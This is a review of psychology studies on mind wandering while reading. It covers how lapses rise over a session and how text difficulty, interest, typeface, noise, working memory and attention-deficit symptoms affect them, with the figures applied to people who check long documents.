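One of the reading samples comes from *Mind wandering increases linearly with text difficulty* (Kahmann, Ozuer and colleagues, 2021). University students read ten non-fiction texts for three minutes each and answered one probe during each text. The texts came in random order, so the later ones were no harder on average. For these readers, *a* is −1.090 and *b* is 0.028. The odds of being off task therefore start at 0.34, a probability of about 25%, and rise by nearly 3% each minute. After 30 minutes they are 2.3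 times as high, at 0.78, a probability of about 44%. The standard error of *b* is 0.007, so the true probability at 30 minutes could plausibly be from 34% to 54%.

Mind wandering rose much more slowly in a second sample. In *When there is noise on Sherlock Holmes*, Steindorf, Pink and colleagues (2023) showed people a detective story in short pieces for 33 minutes and probed them 18 times. With *a* at −2.117 and *b* at 0.014, the model gives a mind-wandering rate of about 11% at the start and 15% after half an hour.

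The other reading samples come from experiments by Mildner and Tamir, Smeekens and Kane, and Stanley and colleagues. The table applies the same formula to all seven:

| Reading sample | People | Start | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahmann and colleagues | 96 | 25% | 34% | 44% |
| Mildner and Tamir | 79 | 21% | 31% | 44% |
| Smeekens and Kane, first sample | 115 | 21% | 37% | 56% |
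| Smeekens and Kane, second sample | 115 | 12% | 31% | 61% |
| Stanley and colleagues, first sample | 82 | 23% | 22% | 20% |
| Stanley and colleagues, second sample | 82 | 11% | 12% | 15% |
| Steindorf and colleagues | 94 | 11% | 13% | 15% |

Stanley's first sample shows no clear trend, because its slight fall is smaller than the standard error. The two highest figures at 30 minutes are the least reliable, because the basic model assumes that the odds rise at a constant rate. Zanesco and colleagues also fitted a version that lets the rise slow down, and in that version both of Smeekens and Kane's samples are below 50% at 30 minutes.

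It is hard to say why the samples differ so much. Kahmann's students read pages of about 400 words, some of them from academic journals, while Steindorf's participants read a Sherlock Holmes story about 29 words at a time. Section length might explain part of the gap, but so might the difficulty of the texts or an engaging plot.

### Why "half the time" is wrong for reading

*Our minds drift more as tasks drag on, researchers find* (Medical Xpress, 2024), a press report on the meta-analysis, put the rate of mind wandering near the end of a task at 50% or more. That figure fits reading much less well than it fits the standard laboratory vigilance task, in which people respond to every digit except a rare one.

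Zanesco and colleagues compared 21 samples of people doing this task (3,447 people) with the seven reading samples (663 people), adjusting for how long each task lasted. Reading started lower and rose more slowly. Their estimates imply these rates for a task of average length:

| Task | Start | After ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard vigilance task | 23% | 49% |
| Reading | 13% | 23% |

Zanesco told Medical Xpress that the team was surprised to find no differences between types of task. That may be a fair summary of whether mind wandering increases over time, since it does in most tasks, but how often minds wander and how fast the rate rises do differ by task. The reading samples are therefore the best starting point for a figure on reading.

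Even these curves may be too low for estimating how much text a team of checkers will miss, which requires the average lapse rate across readers. Steindorf's readers reported lapses at about 19% of probes on average, which is higher than any point on their curve up to 30 minutes. This is probably because the curve describes a typical reader, while the average includes a few people whose minds wandered most of the time.

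Frequent probes may also reduce mind wandering, as they did in the metronome experiment by Seli and colleagues. Kahmann's and Steindorf's readers answered a question every two or three minutes. In a later experiment, *Mind wandering on command*, spontaneous mind wandering was more common when the gaps between probes were longer, but deliberate mind wandering differed little. A person who reads a report without interruption might therefore lapse more often than the curves suggest.

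### The rise over eight short passages

One experiment shows how early the rise in mind wandering begins. In *TL;DR*, Forrin, Mills and colleagues (2020) had 80 undergraduates read eight passages adapted from Wikipedia, on subjects such as Pompeii and Sartre. Each passage was about 516 words long and took roughly three minutes to read. Twice per passage, students were prompted to report whether they were on task, mind wandering on purpose or mind wandering unintentionally. After each passage, they rated its interest and difficulty from 0 to 10 and answered four comprehension questions.

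| Passage | Unintentional | Intentional | All mind wandering | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 3% | 14% | 4.20 |
| 2 | 17% | 7% | 24% | 4.20 |
| 3 | 18% | 13% | 30% | 4.38 |
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 36% | 3.84 |
| 5 | 21% | 17% | 38% | 4.05 |
| 6 | 22% | 15% | 37% | 3.85 |
| 7 | 30% | 17% | 47% | 3.56 |
| 8 | 30% | 15% | 46% | 3.47 |

The rate more than tripled over about 4,100 words, which is not much text for someone who checks reports. Most of the increase came in the first four passages. Students found later passages less interesting and read them faster, taking about eight seconds less on each passage than on the one before. The later passages were not harder, since each student read a random selection and the difficulty ratings showed no significant trend.

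Mind wandering also increased within a single passage, from 31% of first probes to 37% of second probes. All of this increase was in unintentional mind wandering. Forrin and colleagues suggest that readers had more details to keep in mind as a passage went on and could not go back to check them. This could explain some of the rise within a passage, but not the much larger rise across eight passages on unrelated subjects.

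This experiment also shows that frequent testing does not stop mind wandering from increasing. The students knew that questions would follow each passage, but their minds still wandered more with almost every new one.

*Mind wandering during attention performance* describes a longer experiment, in which 90 students read one continuous text, a Dutch version of a Sherlock Holmes story, pressing a key to bring up each word. The task took 30 to 45 minutes, including the comprehension questions, and students answered 25 probes along the way. The researchers chose students who had either many symptoms of inattention or very few.

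Students with few symptoms reported mind wandering at about 24% of probes in the first half and 38% in the second. Those with many symptoms went from about 38% to 40%. The paper reports a significant increase in both groups, but it compares lapse counts from the first 12 probes with counts from the last 13. The extra probe accounts for more than half of the apparent rise in the group with many symptoms. The increase was clear only in the group with few symptoms, who had begun the story more attentively.

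These students had done a long vigilance task before they started reading, so their starting rates may be higher than those of people who read without doing such a task first.

### More text on the screen

Forrin and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test the effect of section length. Each student read eight equally long passages, pressing the spacebar to move on. Four passages appeared one sentence at a time, with about 12.5 words on the screen, and the other four appeared in sections of two to six sentences, or about 30 words. The students answered 1,274 probes in total.

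| | Short sections | Long sections |
|---|---|---|
| All mind wandering | 30.8% | 37.0% |
| Unintentional | 19.5% | 24.1% |
| Intentional | 11.3% | 12.9% |

The overall difference of about six percentage points is small but statistically reliable. In a model that included both section length and time, switching from short to long sections raised the odds of a lapse about as much as reading one and a half more passages. Over a long session, the time a person has already spent reading probably matters more than a modest change in layout.

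Forrin and colleagues argue that readers' minds wander involuntarily during long blocks of text, whereas the phrase "too long; didn't read" suggests that people give up deliberately. They base this on the finding that section length significantly changed only unintentional mind wandering. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they tested intentional and unintentional mind wandering separately and did not test whether section length affected one more than the other. Their estimates are imprecise enough that the two effects could be the same size.

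Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers found the same pattern. *On the relation between reading difficulty and mind-wandering* (Forrin, Risko and Smilek, 2019) began with the finding that minds wander more during hard texts. Hard texts tend to have longer sentences, so they put more words on the screen when researchers show one sentence at a time. Three experiments suggested that this partly explained the effect of difficulty. A fourth kept difficulty constant and varied only the section length, and minds still wandered more during longer sections. Forrin and colleagues add that the earlier work found a similar effect when it compared full pages with single sentences or short paragraphs.

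The researchers propose that people judge how much effort a text will take by how much of it they can see. A large block looks like hard work before they start reading, so they give it less attention. The ratings in the 2020 experiment fit this idea. Students rated passages in long sections as harder, at 4.76 out of 10 against 4.34, although the wording was equally difficult. They did not rate them as significantly less interesting.

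Another possible explanation is the number of key presses. A student had to press the spacebar about 41 times to get through a passage shown in single sentences, but only about 17 times for one shown in longer sections. Each press makes the reader act and brings up new text, which might interrupt a lapse in attention or prevent one. If so, the reader's activity would matter more than the look of the text. Short paragraphs on a scrolling page might then help little, because they would make the text look easier without making the reader do more.

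Reading speed could also play a part. In one of the 2019 comparisons, readers spent 179 seconds on passages in short sections and 163 seconds on the same kind of passage in long sections. The extra key presses may account for the difference, but the researchers also suggest that people may have skimmed the longer sections.

Contrast between the formats may contribute to the effect. Every student in the 2020 experiment read both formats, so a 30-word section could seem demanding after screens with a single sentence. The effect might shrink or disappear for people who read everything in one format. If an employer permanently switched a team to shorter sections, the benefit could wear off.

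The "long" sections in the main experiment were also only about 30 words, and the short ones about 12. This difference doesn't show how people respond to a page of 400 words or a scrolling document of several thousand. The earlier comparisons with full pages are more relevant, but a page is still short compared with a long report.

### Why lapses increase with time

People's performance suggests that their minds really do wander more as a session goes on, and that they aren't just becoming more willing to admit to lapses. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, gave 310 students a ten-minute version of the standard vigilance task. The students whose reported mind wandering rose most also tended to lose the most accuracy (a correlation of −0.48). *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* reports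 the same kind of link in two studies with 730 people.

The traditional explanation for such declines is *depletion*, the idea that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, so a reader has less of it left after half an hour. The rival explanation is that motivation falls, so the reader could still concentrate but no longer wants to as much.

The *opportunity-cost* model proposed by Kurzban and colleagues in 2013 would explain why motivation falls. People can attend to only a few things at once, so reading a report means passing up other activities and thoughts. The longer they read, the more attractive the alternatives become. People feel this as effort and boredom, and their attention moves to something more rewarding, whether or not they mean it to.

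This model fits many laboratory tasks, in which participants don't know at first whether the task will be worth the effort, so they give it a fair try. After a few minutes they learn that it is dull and that doing it well earns them nothing extra. By this reasoning, readers should stay attentive to a document for longer if they keep finding useful things in it.

In *Mind Wandering, Motivation, and Task Performance Over Time* (2020), Brosowsky, DeGutis and colleagues tested whether motivation and attention decline together. They paid 149 online workers to press a key in time with a tone for about 20 minutes. They asked the workers 16 times how deeply their minds were wandering, from 0 to 100, and eight other times how motivated they were, from 1 to 5.

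| Quarter of the task | Depth of mind wandering | Motivation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | 3.8 |
| Second | 42 | 3.5 |
| Third | 49 | 3.2 |
| Fourth | 53 | 3.1 |

Workers with lower motivation also reported deeper mind wandering overall (a correlation of −0.61), and their key presses became less regular as the task went on. But when motivation was high, deeper mind wandering had no clear link with irregular timing. Motivated workers may have noticed their lapses sooner or chosen better moments to drift, although the experiment could not test either idea.

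The motivation account predicts these results, but Brosowsky and colleagues concede that depletion could also explain them. Tired people may lose interest in a task because it has become harder for them. The researchers measured motivation without trying to change it, so they can't tell whether the loss of interest or the difficulty came first.

Schwartzman and colleagues found similar links in the vigilance task, where mind wandering rose more slowly among students who said they had been motivated or interested. For each extra point on a nine-point motivation scale, the rise was smaller by about a fifth of the average rise. But students gave these ratings after the task, and those who remembered drifting may have concluded that they hadn't cared much. Mind wandering also rose more slowly among students who found the task harder, which is hard to reconcile with a simple depletion account,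 in which harder work should use up attention faster.

In the Sherlock Holmes experiment, Steindorf and colleagues asked people about their motivation and exhaustion before, halfway through and after the story, which some read and others heard. Mind wandering correlated only weakly with motivation at the start (−0.17) but more strongly with motivation at the end (−0.64). This fits the idea that people learn during a task whether it is worth their attention, although mind wandering may also have made the story harder to follow and so less appealing. Exhaustion also changed over the session, and more exhausted people reported more mind wandering, so the data support both accounts.

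A better test would change motivation and measure the effect on attention. Forrin and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Seli and colleagues in which motivating instructions reduced both intentional and unintentional mind wandering during an attention task. This shows that motivation can affect how often minds wander, but to show that falling motivation causes the rise over time, researchers would need to restore motivation partway through. A bonus offered after 30 minutes should bring people's attention back if they had simply stopped caring, whereas people who had used up a resource should need a rest.

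So far, the motivation account explains more of the findings than fatigue does, including the loss of interest over Forrin's eight passages. The findings don't rule out fatigue, though, and the same reader could easily be both tired and unmotivated.

### Beyond the first hour

Very little of this evidence covers sessions like those people spend reviewing long documents at work. Kahmann's students read for 30 minutes and Steindorf's participants for 33, while the Dutch students took 45 minutes at most. Forrin's students had an hour but spent part of it answering questions.

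The growth curves can't safely be used to predict mind wandering over longer reading times. If the basic formula still applied after two hours, Kahmann's readers would be off task 91% of the time and Steindorf's only 39%. Neither forecast is sensible, because the rise tends to slow down. In one of the vigilance tasks in *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance*, mind wandering increased from the first quarter to the second and then levelled off. Zanesco and colleagues also found that the rate rose more slowly per minute in longer tasks.

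A plateau in mind wandering would help readers in long sessions, but how much it helps depends on its level. A reader whose rate levels off at 20% after half an hour could still read most of a long report attentively, but at 50% they would miss half of what remained.

People at work also take breaks, switch documents and sometimes stop to write comments. These changes might restore attention fully, partly or only for a few minutes. Forrin's students rated each passage, answered questions and then moved to a new subject, but their minds still wandered more as the session went on. This weakly suggests that short changes of activity do not fully restore attention.

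## Difficulty, interest and boredom

Readers' minds can wander at very different rates during equally long texts, depending on how difficult the text is and how much the subject interests them. The effect of difficulty is more puzzling, because most experiments with texts have found that minds wander more when the text is harder, while in simple laboratory tasks they usually wander less as the task gets harder. Steindorf and colleagues cite this laboratory pattern in memory tasks that make people keep more in mind, and in visually demanding searches.

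### Why a hard text might lose its reader

A vigilance task requires no understanding, so a harder version leaves less capacity for other thoughts. Reading is different because readers have to build a situation model. This model helps hold their attention because it lets them guess what might come next and tell which details matter. If a text is too hard for them to form a model, they read each sentence in isolation, which does little to keep out unrelated thoughts.

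Steindorf and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Smallwood and others that fits this explanation. Readers of a crime story who had followed the plot were attentive when clues to the villain's identity appeared, while readers who understood the plot less well often zoned out at those points. The experiment doesn't show which came first, because earlier lapses in attention may have caused the poorer understanding.

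Kahmann and colleagues propose that people also weigh the effort of reading against what they expect to gain. A harder text demands more effort for the same reward, so at some point they stop trying. Giving up this way seems more deliberate than losing the thread. Both may occur, since a 2019 experiment by Soemer and Schiefele, which Kahmann and colleagues review, found that harder texts went with more intentional and more unintentional mind wandering.

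### Harder wording, more lapses

The debate about reading began with a 2013 experiment by Feng, D'Mello and Graesser. Forrin's *How Reading Difficulty Influences Mind-Wandering* (2016) contrasts its result with the usual effect of task difficulty. In the experiment, eighty US undergraduates read eight passages from a standard reading test, averaging about 260 words each. The researchers wrote an easier version of every passage, with simpler sentences and more common words. The originals averaged 10.9 and the easier versions 8.9 on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which estimates a US school grade from the length of words and sentences. Each student read four passages in the original version and the other four in the easier version, one sentence at a time.

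Students reported mind wandering at 42.3% of probes in the hard versions and 36.2% in the easy ones. The rewriting kept the content the same, so the subject matter cannot explain the difference. Extra reading time probably doesn't explain it either, since students spent about 5.5 minutes on the hard passages and 5.25 on the easy ones. The effect was small, and the statistical evidence for it was modest (p = 0.03).

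D'Mello and Mills list several replications. In one, Mills, D'Mello and colleagues (*What makes learning fun*) randomly assigned 59 people to an easy or difficult text on a topic chosen by either the reader or the experimenter. In another, Soemer, Idsardi and colleagues (2019, *Mind wandering and reading comprehension in secondary school children*) gave 125 eighth-graders an easy, moderately difficult or difficult version of an informational text. Pupils given harder versions reported more mind wandering and less interest in the topic.

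Kahmann and colleagues tested a much wider range of difficulty. Their ten texts, about animals or political history, came from sources ranging from children's magazines to academic journals and formed five difficulty levels, from about grade 6 to grade 16. The 89 students in the analysis reported mind wandering at 38.9% of probes, and each step up in level multiplied the odds of mind wandering by 1.29. For a typical student, this implies a rate of about 27% on the easiest texts and 50% on the hardest.

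To get a wide range of difficulty, the researchers chose existing texts instead of rewriting them, so the harder ones also differed in content. With only two texts at each level, a single dull article could noticeably change the trend. Section length partly explained the effect of difficulty in *On the relation between reading difficulty and mind-wandering*, but it is an unlikely explanation here because Kahmann's students saw pages of about 400 words at every level.

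It is fairly certain that students' minds wander more when a text is harder, because both kinds of experiment support this. The size of the effect is much less certain.

### Is there an ideal level of difficulty?

Kahmann and colleagues predicted that readers would lapse most often in very easy and very hard texts, but they found no sign of this U-shaped pattern. Studies of other learning tasks have found it.

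D'Mello and Mills discuss a 2016 study in which Xu and Metcalfe had students learn English–Spanish word pairs. In the largest of its three experiments, with 86 students, minds wandered less on pairs of medium difficulty than on easy or difficult ones. But when the researchers divided the students by test score, only the middle third showed this pattern. The best learners' minds wandered most on easy pairs and the weakest learners' on difficult ones, so the level of difficulty that best held attention depended on what each person already knew.

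The two smaller experiments matched the pairs to each student's knowledge. Students' minds clearly wandered more on difficult pairs than on pairs they had nearly mastered. The difference between easy and nearly mastered pairs was not statistically significant in either experiment, so the evidence that minds also wander more on easy pairs is weaker.

In a 2019 study of maths problems, also described by D'Mello and Mills, Randall and colleagues found that people's minds wandered more during very easy and very hard problems than during those in between. They theorise that effort helps most with problems of medium difficulty. People can solve very easy problems without full attention and fail very hard ones even when they concentrate, so in either case they lose little by thinking of something else.

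Kahmann and colleagues suggest that even a simple text takes effort to understand, which may be why easy texts don't increase mind wandering the way easy word pairs do. Novelty could matter too. Xu and Metcalfe's students saw each word pair about eight times in the smaller experiments and 20 times in the largest, whereas a simple article can still tell readers something new. The students in Kahmann and colleagues' study rated the easiest texts among the most interesting.

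Rereading a text removes much of its novelty. According to D'Mello and Mills, Phillips and colleagues found in 2016 that people's minds wandered more when they reread a text than when they first read it, and more than the minds of people who read it only once. Martin and colleagues later found the same with rewatched lectures. D'Mello and Mills suggest this is partly because a second reading uses less mental capacity. It also comes later in the session, when minds tend to wander more.

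A checker who reads a whole document twice should therefore expect to be less attentive the second time. Rereading a paragraph they missed is different, because much of it will be new to them. Reading with a new purpose, such as checking only the figures, might also help, but these experiments did not test that.

### Interest and difficulty

In the experiment by Kahmann and colleagues, mind wandering correlated much more strongly with interest (−0.39) than with difficulty (0.16). Students rated each text from 1 to 5 for interest, and the odds of mind wandering fell by more than half with each extra point. For a typical student, the results imply mind wandering at about 53% of probes in a text rated 2, 32% in a text rated 3 and 17% in a text rated 4. Difficulty no longer predicted mind wandering once the analysis controlled for interest.

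Perhaps hard texts cause lapses mainly because people find them less interesting. Soemer and Schiefele's 2019 results fit this idea, since interest statistically accounted for the whole link between difficulty and mind wandering. But this kind of analysis cannot establish whether low interest came before the mind wandering or after it. Students in Kahmann's study rated their interest after reading, and someone whose mind wandered through half an article may call it dull because they missed the interesting parts.

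Fulmer, D'Mello and colleagues (2015), in *Interest-based text preference moderates the effect of text difficulty on engagement*, avoided this problem by asking about interest first. Students ranked the titles of four texts on research methods by how much they wanted to read them, then read all four, some in easy versions and some in difficult ones. The results differ from those of Kahmann and colleagues:

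| Experiment | Less interesting texts | More interesting texts |
|---|---|---|
| Fulmer and colleagues | More mind wandering in easy versions | No effect of difficulty |
| Kahmann and colleagues | No clear effect of difficulty | More mind wandering in harder texts |

In the first experiment, the effect of difficulty disappeared when readers were interested in the text and reversed when they were not. The reversal fits the account in which unrelated thoughts use spare mental resources, because an easy text that a reader doesn't care about leaves plenty of capacity for other thoughts.

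Kahmann and colleagues suggest a different explanation for their own pattern, which is that people may be unwilling to put much effort into a dull text however easy it is, so difficulty matters only once they are interested. They advise great caution, because they had not planned this test and the pattern did not hold when they used students' own ratings of difficulty. The easy and difficult versions in the first experiment were also about two school grades apart, while the texts in the second spanned about nine.

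How interest changes the effect of difficulty is therefore unsettled. The evidence that interested readers report fewer lapses is much clearer, although part of that link probably arises because mind wandering reduces interest. Soemer, Gericke and Schiefele (2025) examined both over the course of reading in *Reciprocal relations between interest and mind wandering*. *The effects of motivational variables on mind wandering during reading*, the final report on a project supported by the German research funder DFG, summarises the results. Interest at one point predicted later mind wandering, and mind wandering predicted later interest. Interest in the topic itself also seemed to affect how much readers' minds wandered overall.

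People who review documents at work rarely choose the subject. A reviewer who starts with little interest may lose focus, miss the parts that would have engaged them, and then find the rest even duller.

### Boredom as cause and consequence

Boredom is harder to assess because most of these experiments asked about interest or motivation instead. Low interest is not quite the same as boredom, since someone with no interest in a tax notice can still read it attentively to find out what they owe.

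People commonly assume that boredom makes their minds wander. In their 2013 experiment, Feng and colleagues told students that this can happen "because you are bored or tired", so students who noticed that they were bored may have been quicker to report a lapse.

Boredom can plausibly cause lapses of attention, as the opportunity-cost model suggests. Xu and Metcalfe point out that very easy work bores people because it doesn't challenge them, while very hard work can become frustrating and tedious. A report could therefore bore both an expert who knows all of it and a novice who can't follow it.

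Lapses may also cause boredom. Steindorf and colleagues suggest that people whose minds drift make more mistakes, become frustrated or bored, and then lose motivation. The two-way link between interest and mind wandering makes such a loop plausible. But to show that boredom itself causes lapses, researchers would have to make some readers more bored without changing how hard the text is, then compare their lapses with those of other readers.

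### Text that is hard to see or hear

A text can also be difficult because the words are hard to make out, even if their meaning is simple. In *The effect of disfluency on mind wandering during text comprehension* (2017), Faber, Mills and colleagues reported that people's minds wandered less when they read a text in grey Comic Sans than in black Arial. The proposed reason was that slightly awkward letters take up mental capacity that stray thoughts would otherwise use, without making the text harder to understand. If so, changing the typeface would be a very easy way to keep readers attentive.

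*Demotivated, but still attentive* describes a close repetition of the experiment in 2022, published in 2025, with a third typeface, the ornate Edwardian Script. The researchers expected Comic Sans to reduce lapses and the script to increase them. Each of 151 people, nearly all students, read a German scientific article in one of the typefaces:

| | Black Arial | Grey Comic Sans | Grey Edwardian Script |
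|---|---|---|---|
| How much the presentation hindered reading (1–6) | 2.69 | 3.45 | 5.75 |
| Mind wandering | 33.2% | 35.1% | 37.4% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 56.4% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| Motivation while reading (1–6) | 4.32 | 3.90 | 3.57 |

The differences in mind wandering and comprehension were not statistically significant. The researchers calculated that their data on mind wandering were about 18 times more likely if the typeface had no effect than if it had one. The result is less conclusive than this ratio suggests, because the script could plausibly have lowered the odds of a lapse by as much as 15% or raised them by as much as 73%, compared with Arial. The experiment therefore gives better evidence against a large benefit than against some harm.

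Motivation fell significantly as the text became harder to read. People also rated the article as less interesting in the script font than in Arial, at 3.15 out of 6 against 3.94. If low motivation and interest readily caused lapses, mind wandering should have increased too, but it rose by only about four percentage points, which could be chance. Perhaps the drop in motivation was too small to matter much, or perhaps motivation and attention are usually linked partly because lapses reduce motivation.

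In their Sherlock Holmes experiment, Steindorf and colleagues made the story much harder to see or hear. Some people read it against a dense black-and-white speckle, and others listened to it through a hiss about as loud as the narrator. The researchers had predicted that noise might help people concentrate, but found the opposite:

| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mind wandering while reading | 15.8% | 21.5% |
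| Mind wandering while listening | 18.7% | 27.9% |

The increase was statistically significant across both formats. The evidence for reading by itself is weaker, because the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points, larger than the difference. The probes also had only two possible answers, on the story or off it, so some of the extra "mind wandering" may have been distraction by the noise.

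Both groups had similar motivation at the start, but by the middle of the story it was lower in the group with noise. In an unplanned analysis, this drop in motivation accounted for the link between noise and mind wandering. In the typeface experiment, by contrast, motivation fell without a clear increase in lapses.

The noise and typeface results don't necessarily conflict, because mild difficulty could help while severe difficulty does harm. Faber and colleagues found that people did not consider the Comic Sans text harder to read, whereas the noise clearly made the story harder to follow. However, the replication used the same Comic Sans style and showed no benefit.

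The two typeface experiments differed in other ways. Faber and colleagues recruited online workers, who read about 1,500 words and answered nine probes. A conference abstract, also titled *The effect of disfluency on mind wandering during text comprehension*, reports 208 participants. The replication took place in a laboratory and used a harder text of about 2,800 words, with 14 probes. Its researchers suggest that online workers may respond differently from students because their abilities vary more. Within their own sample, though, they found no sign that the typeface's effect depended on reading speed or comprehension.

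The finding of no benefit is better supported, because the researchers published their plan in advance and confirmed that people found the less readable typefaces harder to read. One repetition with a different population can't prove that the original finding was a fluke, but the original finding is a poor reason to set reports in Comic Sans. A clear copy is safer than a bad scan, since heavy visual noise may increase lapses and can hide words even from an attentive reader.

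## Differences between readers: capacity, motivation and intention

People reading the same clear copy of a report can still differ widely in how often their attention lapses, as the students who read the ecology lecture did. Researchers have tried to explain such differences by working memory capacity, attention-deficit symptoms, alertness and motivation. They have also asked how often readers let their minds wander on purpose.

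### How a memory test might predict attention

Psychologists usually measure working memory capacity with *complex span tasks*, in which people memorise a list while doing something else. In operation span, a person judges whether an equation is correct and then sees a letter to remember. After three to seven rounds, they click on the letters in order. Reading span replaces the equations with sentences, and the person judges whether each one makes sense. In symmetry span, people judge whether patterns are symmetrical and remember the positions of red squares in a grid. The score is the number of items recalled in the right position. Researchers often discard results from people who get too many judgements wrong, since those people may have attended only to the list.

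People who do well on these tests also tend to be better at ignoring distractions and holding back habitual responses. In *Working memory capacity does not always support future-oriented mind wandering*, McVay, Unsworth and colleagues (2013) reason that the same control should also keep out distracting thoughts.

If so, capacity should matter most in tasks that call for control, and most of the studies reviewed fit this. In a week-long study of daily life, people with lower capacity reported more mind wandering during activities that required concentration, but not during easy ones. When people only had to press a key each time they breathed out, those with *higher* capacity reported more mind wandering, as if they had attention to spare. *The contribution of latent factors of executive functioning to mind wandering* describes a later study in which capacity did not predict how much people's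 minds wandered overall in daily life, but people with higher capacity reduced their mind wandering more when they tried harder to concentrate. Capacity therefore seems to help mainly when a task is demanding and the person is making an effort.

### Capacity and lapses during reading

The best-known study of capacity and reading is by McVay and Kane (2012), who tested 242 undergraduates in North Carolina over three 90-minute sessions. The students took all three span tasks and read the first five chapters of *War and Peace*, about 8,000 words, with 20 thought probes. They also read a journal article about media bias and did two attention tasks, again with probes.

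At each probe, students said what they had been thinking about: the text, how well they understood it, the past, the future, their current state or something else. McVay and Kane counted the last four answers as mind wandering. Students with lower capacity reported more of it and understood less of what they read. Students whose minds wandered often in one task tended to report the same in the others, so how often a reader's mind wanders partly reflects a lasting difference between people.

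Unsworth and McMillan (2013), in *Mind wandering and reading comprehension*, found the same links among 150 undergraduates in Oregon, who read 17 paragraphs of a political science textbook with six probes. The students also rated their interest and motivation, and both ratings predicted lapses independently of capacity.

McVay and colleagues used the answers from both studies to test a prediction of the rival theory, in which mind wandering uses spare mental resources. Planning the future probably takes more effort than recalling the past, so if the theory is right, people with higher capacity should think about the future more when their minds wander. An earlier study with a simple reaction task had found this, but in the two reading studies, higher capacity was weakly to modestly correlated with thinking about the future less.

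*Working memory capacity and (in)voluntary mind wandering* (Soemer and Schiefele, 2020) gives the clearest figures on the size of the link between capacity and lapses. The analysis covers 179 students who took two span tasks and read three texts of roughly 900 to 1,300 words, on global airflows, stock market bubbles and how people represent knowledge. Probes appeared every 60 to 90 seconds, and students reported lapses at 40% of them.

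The correlations imply that a student one standard deviation above average in capacity would report lapses at about 33% of probes. Capacity accounts for about 5% of the variation in lapse rates in these data, which matches Kane and McVay's estimate. An employer who used a memory test to choose document checkers would therefore still hire many people whose minds wander a lot. By the same calculation, a student one standard deviation above average in interest would report lapses at about 26% of probes, although students rated their interest after reading.

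### How much of the link runs through lapses

Readers with higher capacity understand more, and McVay and Kane concluded that fewer lapses are part of the reason, as did Unsworth and McMillan. Both pairs used *mediation analysis*, which here divides the link between capacity and comprehension into a part explained by lapses and a part that is not. To calculate the part explained by lapses, researchers estimate how much lapses change with capacity and how much comprehension changes with lapses among readers of equal capacity, then multiply the two results.

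In both studies the mediation was partial, meaning that lapses accounted for some of the link but not all of it. Soemer and Schiefele's estimates show how the calculation works:

| Route from capacity to comprehension | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Through unintentional lapses | −0.13 × −0.24 | 0.03 |
| Through intentional lapses | −0.11 × −0.28 | 0.03 |
| Every other route | – | 0.25 |

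A reader one standard deviation higher in capacity would score about 0.31 standard deviations higher in comprehension, and about 0.06 of that, or roughly a fifth, would come from having fewer lapses. The true share may be larger, because a few probes per person measure mind wandering only roughly, and rough measurement usually makes a mediating factor look less important than it is.

This interpretation assumes that capacity affects lapses and that lapses affect comprehension, but the analysis cannot test that order. Students with lower capacity might first have trouble following the text and then start thinking about something else as a result. Poor comprehension would then be causing the lapses, and the same correlations would appear.

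Some other ability might also explain the pattern. Van Dyke, Johns and Kukona (2014), in *Low working memory capacity is only spuriously related to poor reading comprehension*, argue that low capacity does not itself make people poor readers. In a doctoral thesis, Spillers (2017) found that the ability to retrieve information from long-term memory predicted comprehension, while control of attention contributed little. If that is right, the ability to keep out stray thoughts can explain only a small part of why some people understand more of what they read.

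A low score on a capacity test may partly reflect the same tendency to mind-wander that it is supposed to explain. *The Role of Mind-Wandering in Measurements of General Aptitude* (2012) reports four studies in which researchers placed thought probes inside aptitude tests. People whose minds wandered more during a test did worse on it.

It is fairly well established that readers with lower capacity report more lapses in demanding texts. The mediation results are consistent with lapses somewhat reducing those readers' comprehension, but they are much weaker evidence of cause and effect.

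### Attention-deficit symptoms, tiredness and age

Some readers' minds wander a lot even though their working memory is as good as other readers'. Among the Dutch students who read a Sherlock Holmes story word by word, those with many symptoms of inattention mind-wandered more than the others until the second half. According to *Mind wandering during attention performance*, the two groups scored almost identically on operation span, a working memory test, at 42.4 and 42.8. The high-symptom group also understood slightly less of the story, answering about 11 of 20 questions correctly, compared with 12.4 for the other group.

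Low mood was another possible explanation, since the high-symptom students also reported more signs of depression and more intrusive, repetitive thoughts about bad events. Before the reading, the researchers used music and short statements to put some students in a sad mood and others in a happy one. The induced mood made no significant difference to how often their minds wandered while reading. The difference between the symptom groups also remained after the researchers adjusted for depression scores.

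These students had no diagnosis of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the researchers had picked the highest and lowest scorers from a pool of 850, so readers with more typical scores would probably differ less. The paper also reviews earlier work linking ADHD symptoms to unintentional but not intentional mind wandering. In Shaw and Giambra's study, students who said they had been diagnosed with ADHD in childhood reported the most unintentional lapses during an attention task. Inattentive readers do not seem to let their minds wander on purpose more than other people do.

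A person's attention also varies from day to day. Robison and Unsworth (2018), in *Cognitive and Contextual Correlates of Spontaneous and Deliberate Mind-Wandering*, describe a sleep experiment by Poh and colleagues. One group stayed awake in a laboratory all night, while another could sleep for up to nine hours. In the morning, both groups searched for targets on a screen. In the demanding version of the task, the sleep-deprived group reported more mind wandering and was less often aware of it. The experiment tested visual search rather than reading, and few checkers work after a night without sleep, but the result suggests that very tired people are worse judges of their own attention.

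Age differences are harder to explain by capacity, because older adults often report fewer lapses than younger ones even though working memory capacity tends to decline with age. Older volunteers may care more about the task than students who take part for course credit, or they may be more reluctant to admit that their minds have wandered. These reports give an employer no reason to expect older checkers' minds to wander more.

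### Lapses that readers choose

Some lapses are intentional, as when a reader tires of a report and decides to think about something else. To separate these from unintentional lapses, Soemer and Schiefele asked students at each probe whether they had been thinking about something related to the text, voluntarily thinking about something unrelated, or involuntarily doing so. Other researchers first ask whether the reader was paying attention and, if not, whether the lapse was intentional.

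People seem to find it easy to classify their lapses as intentional or unintentional. Seli and colleagues mention a study in which participants could describe a lapse as both but hardly ever did. Their answers could still be wrong, for instance if they did not want to admit that they had stopped trying. A single answer also cannot describe a lapse that began by accident and then continued by choice.

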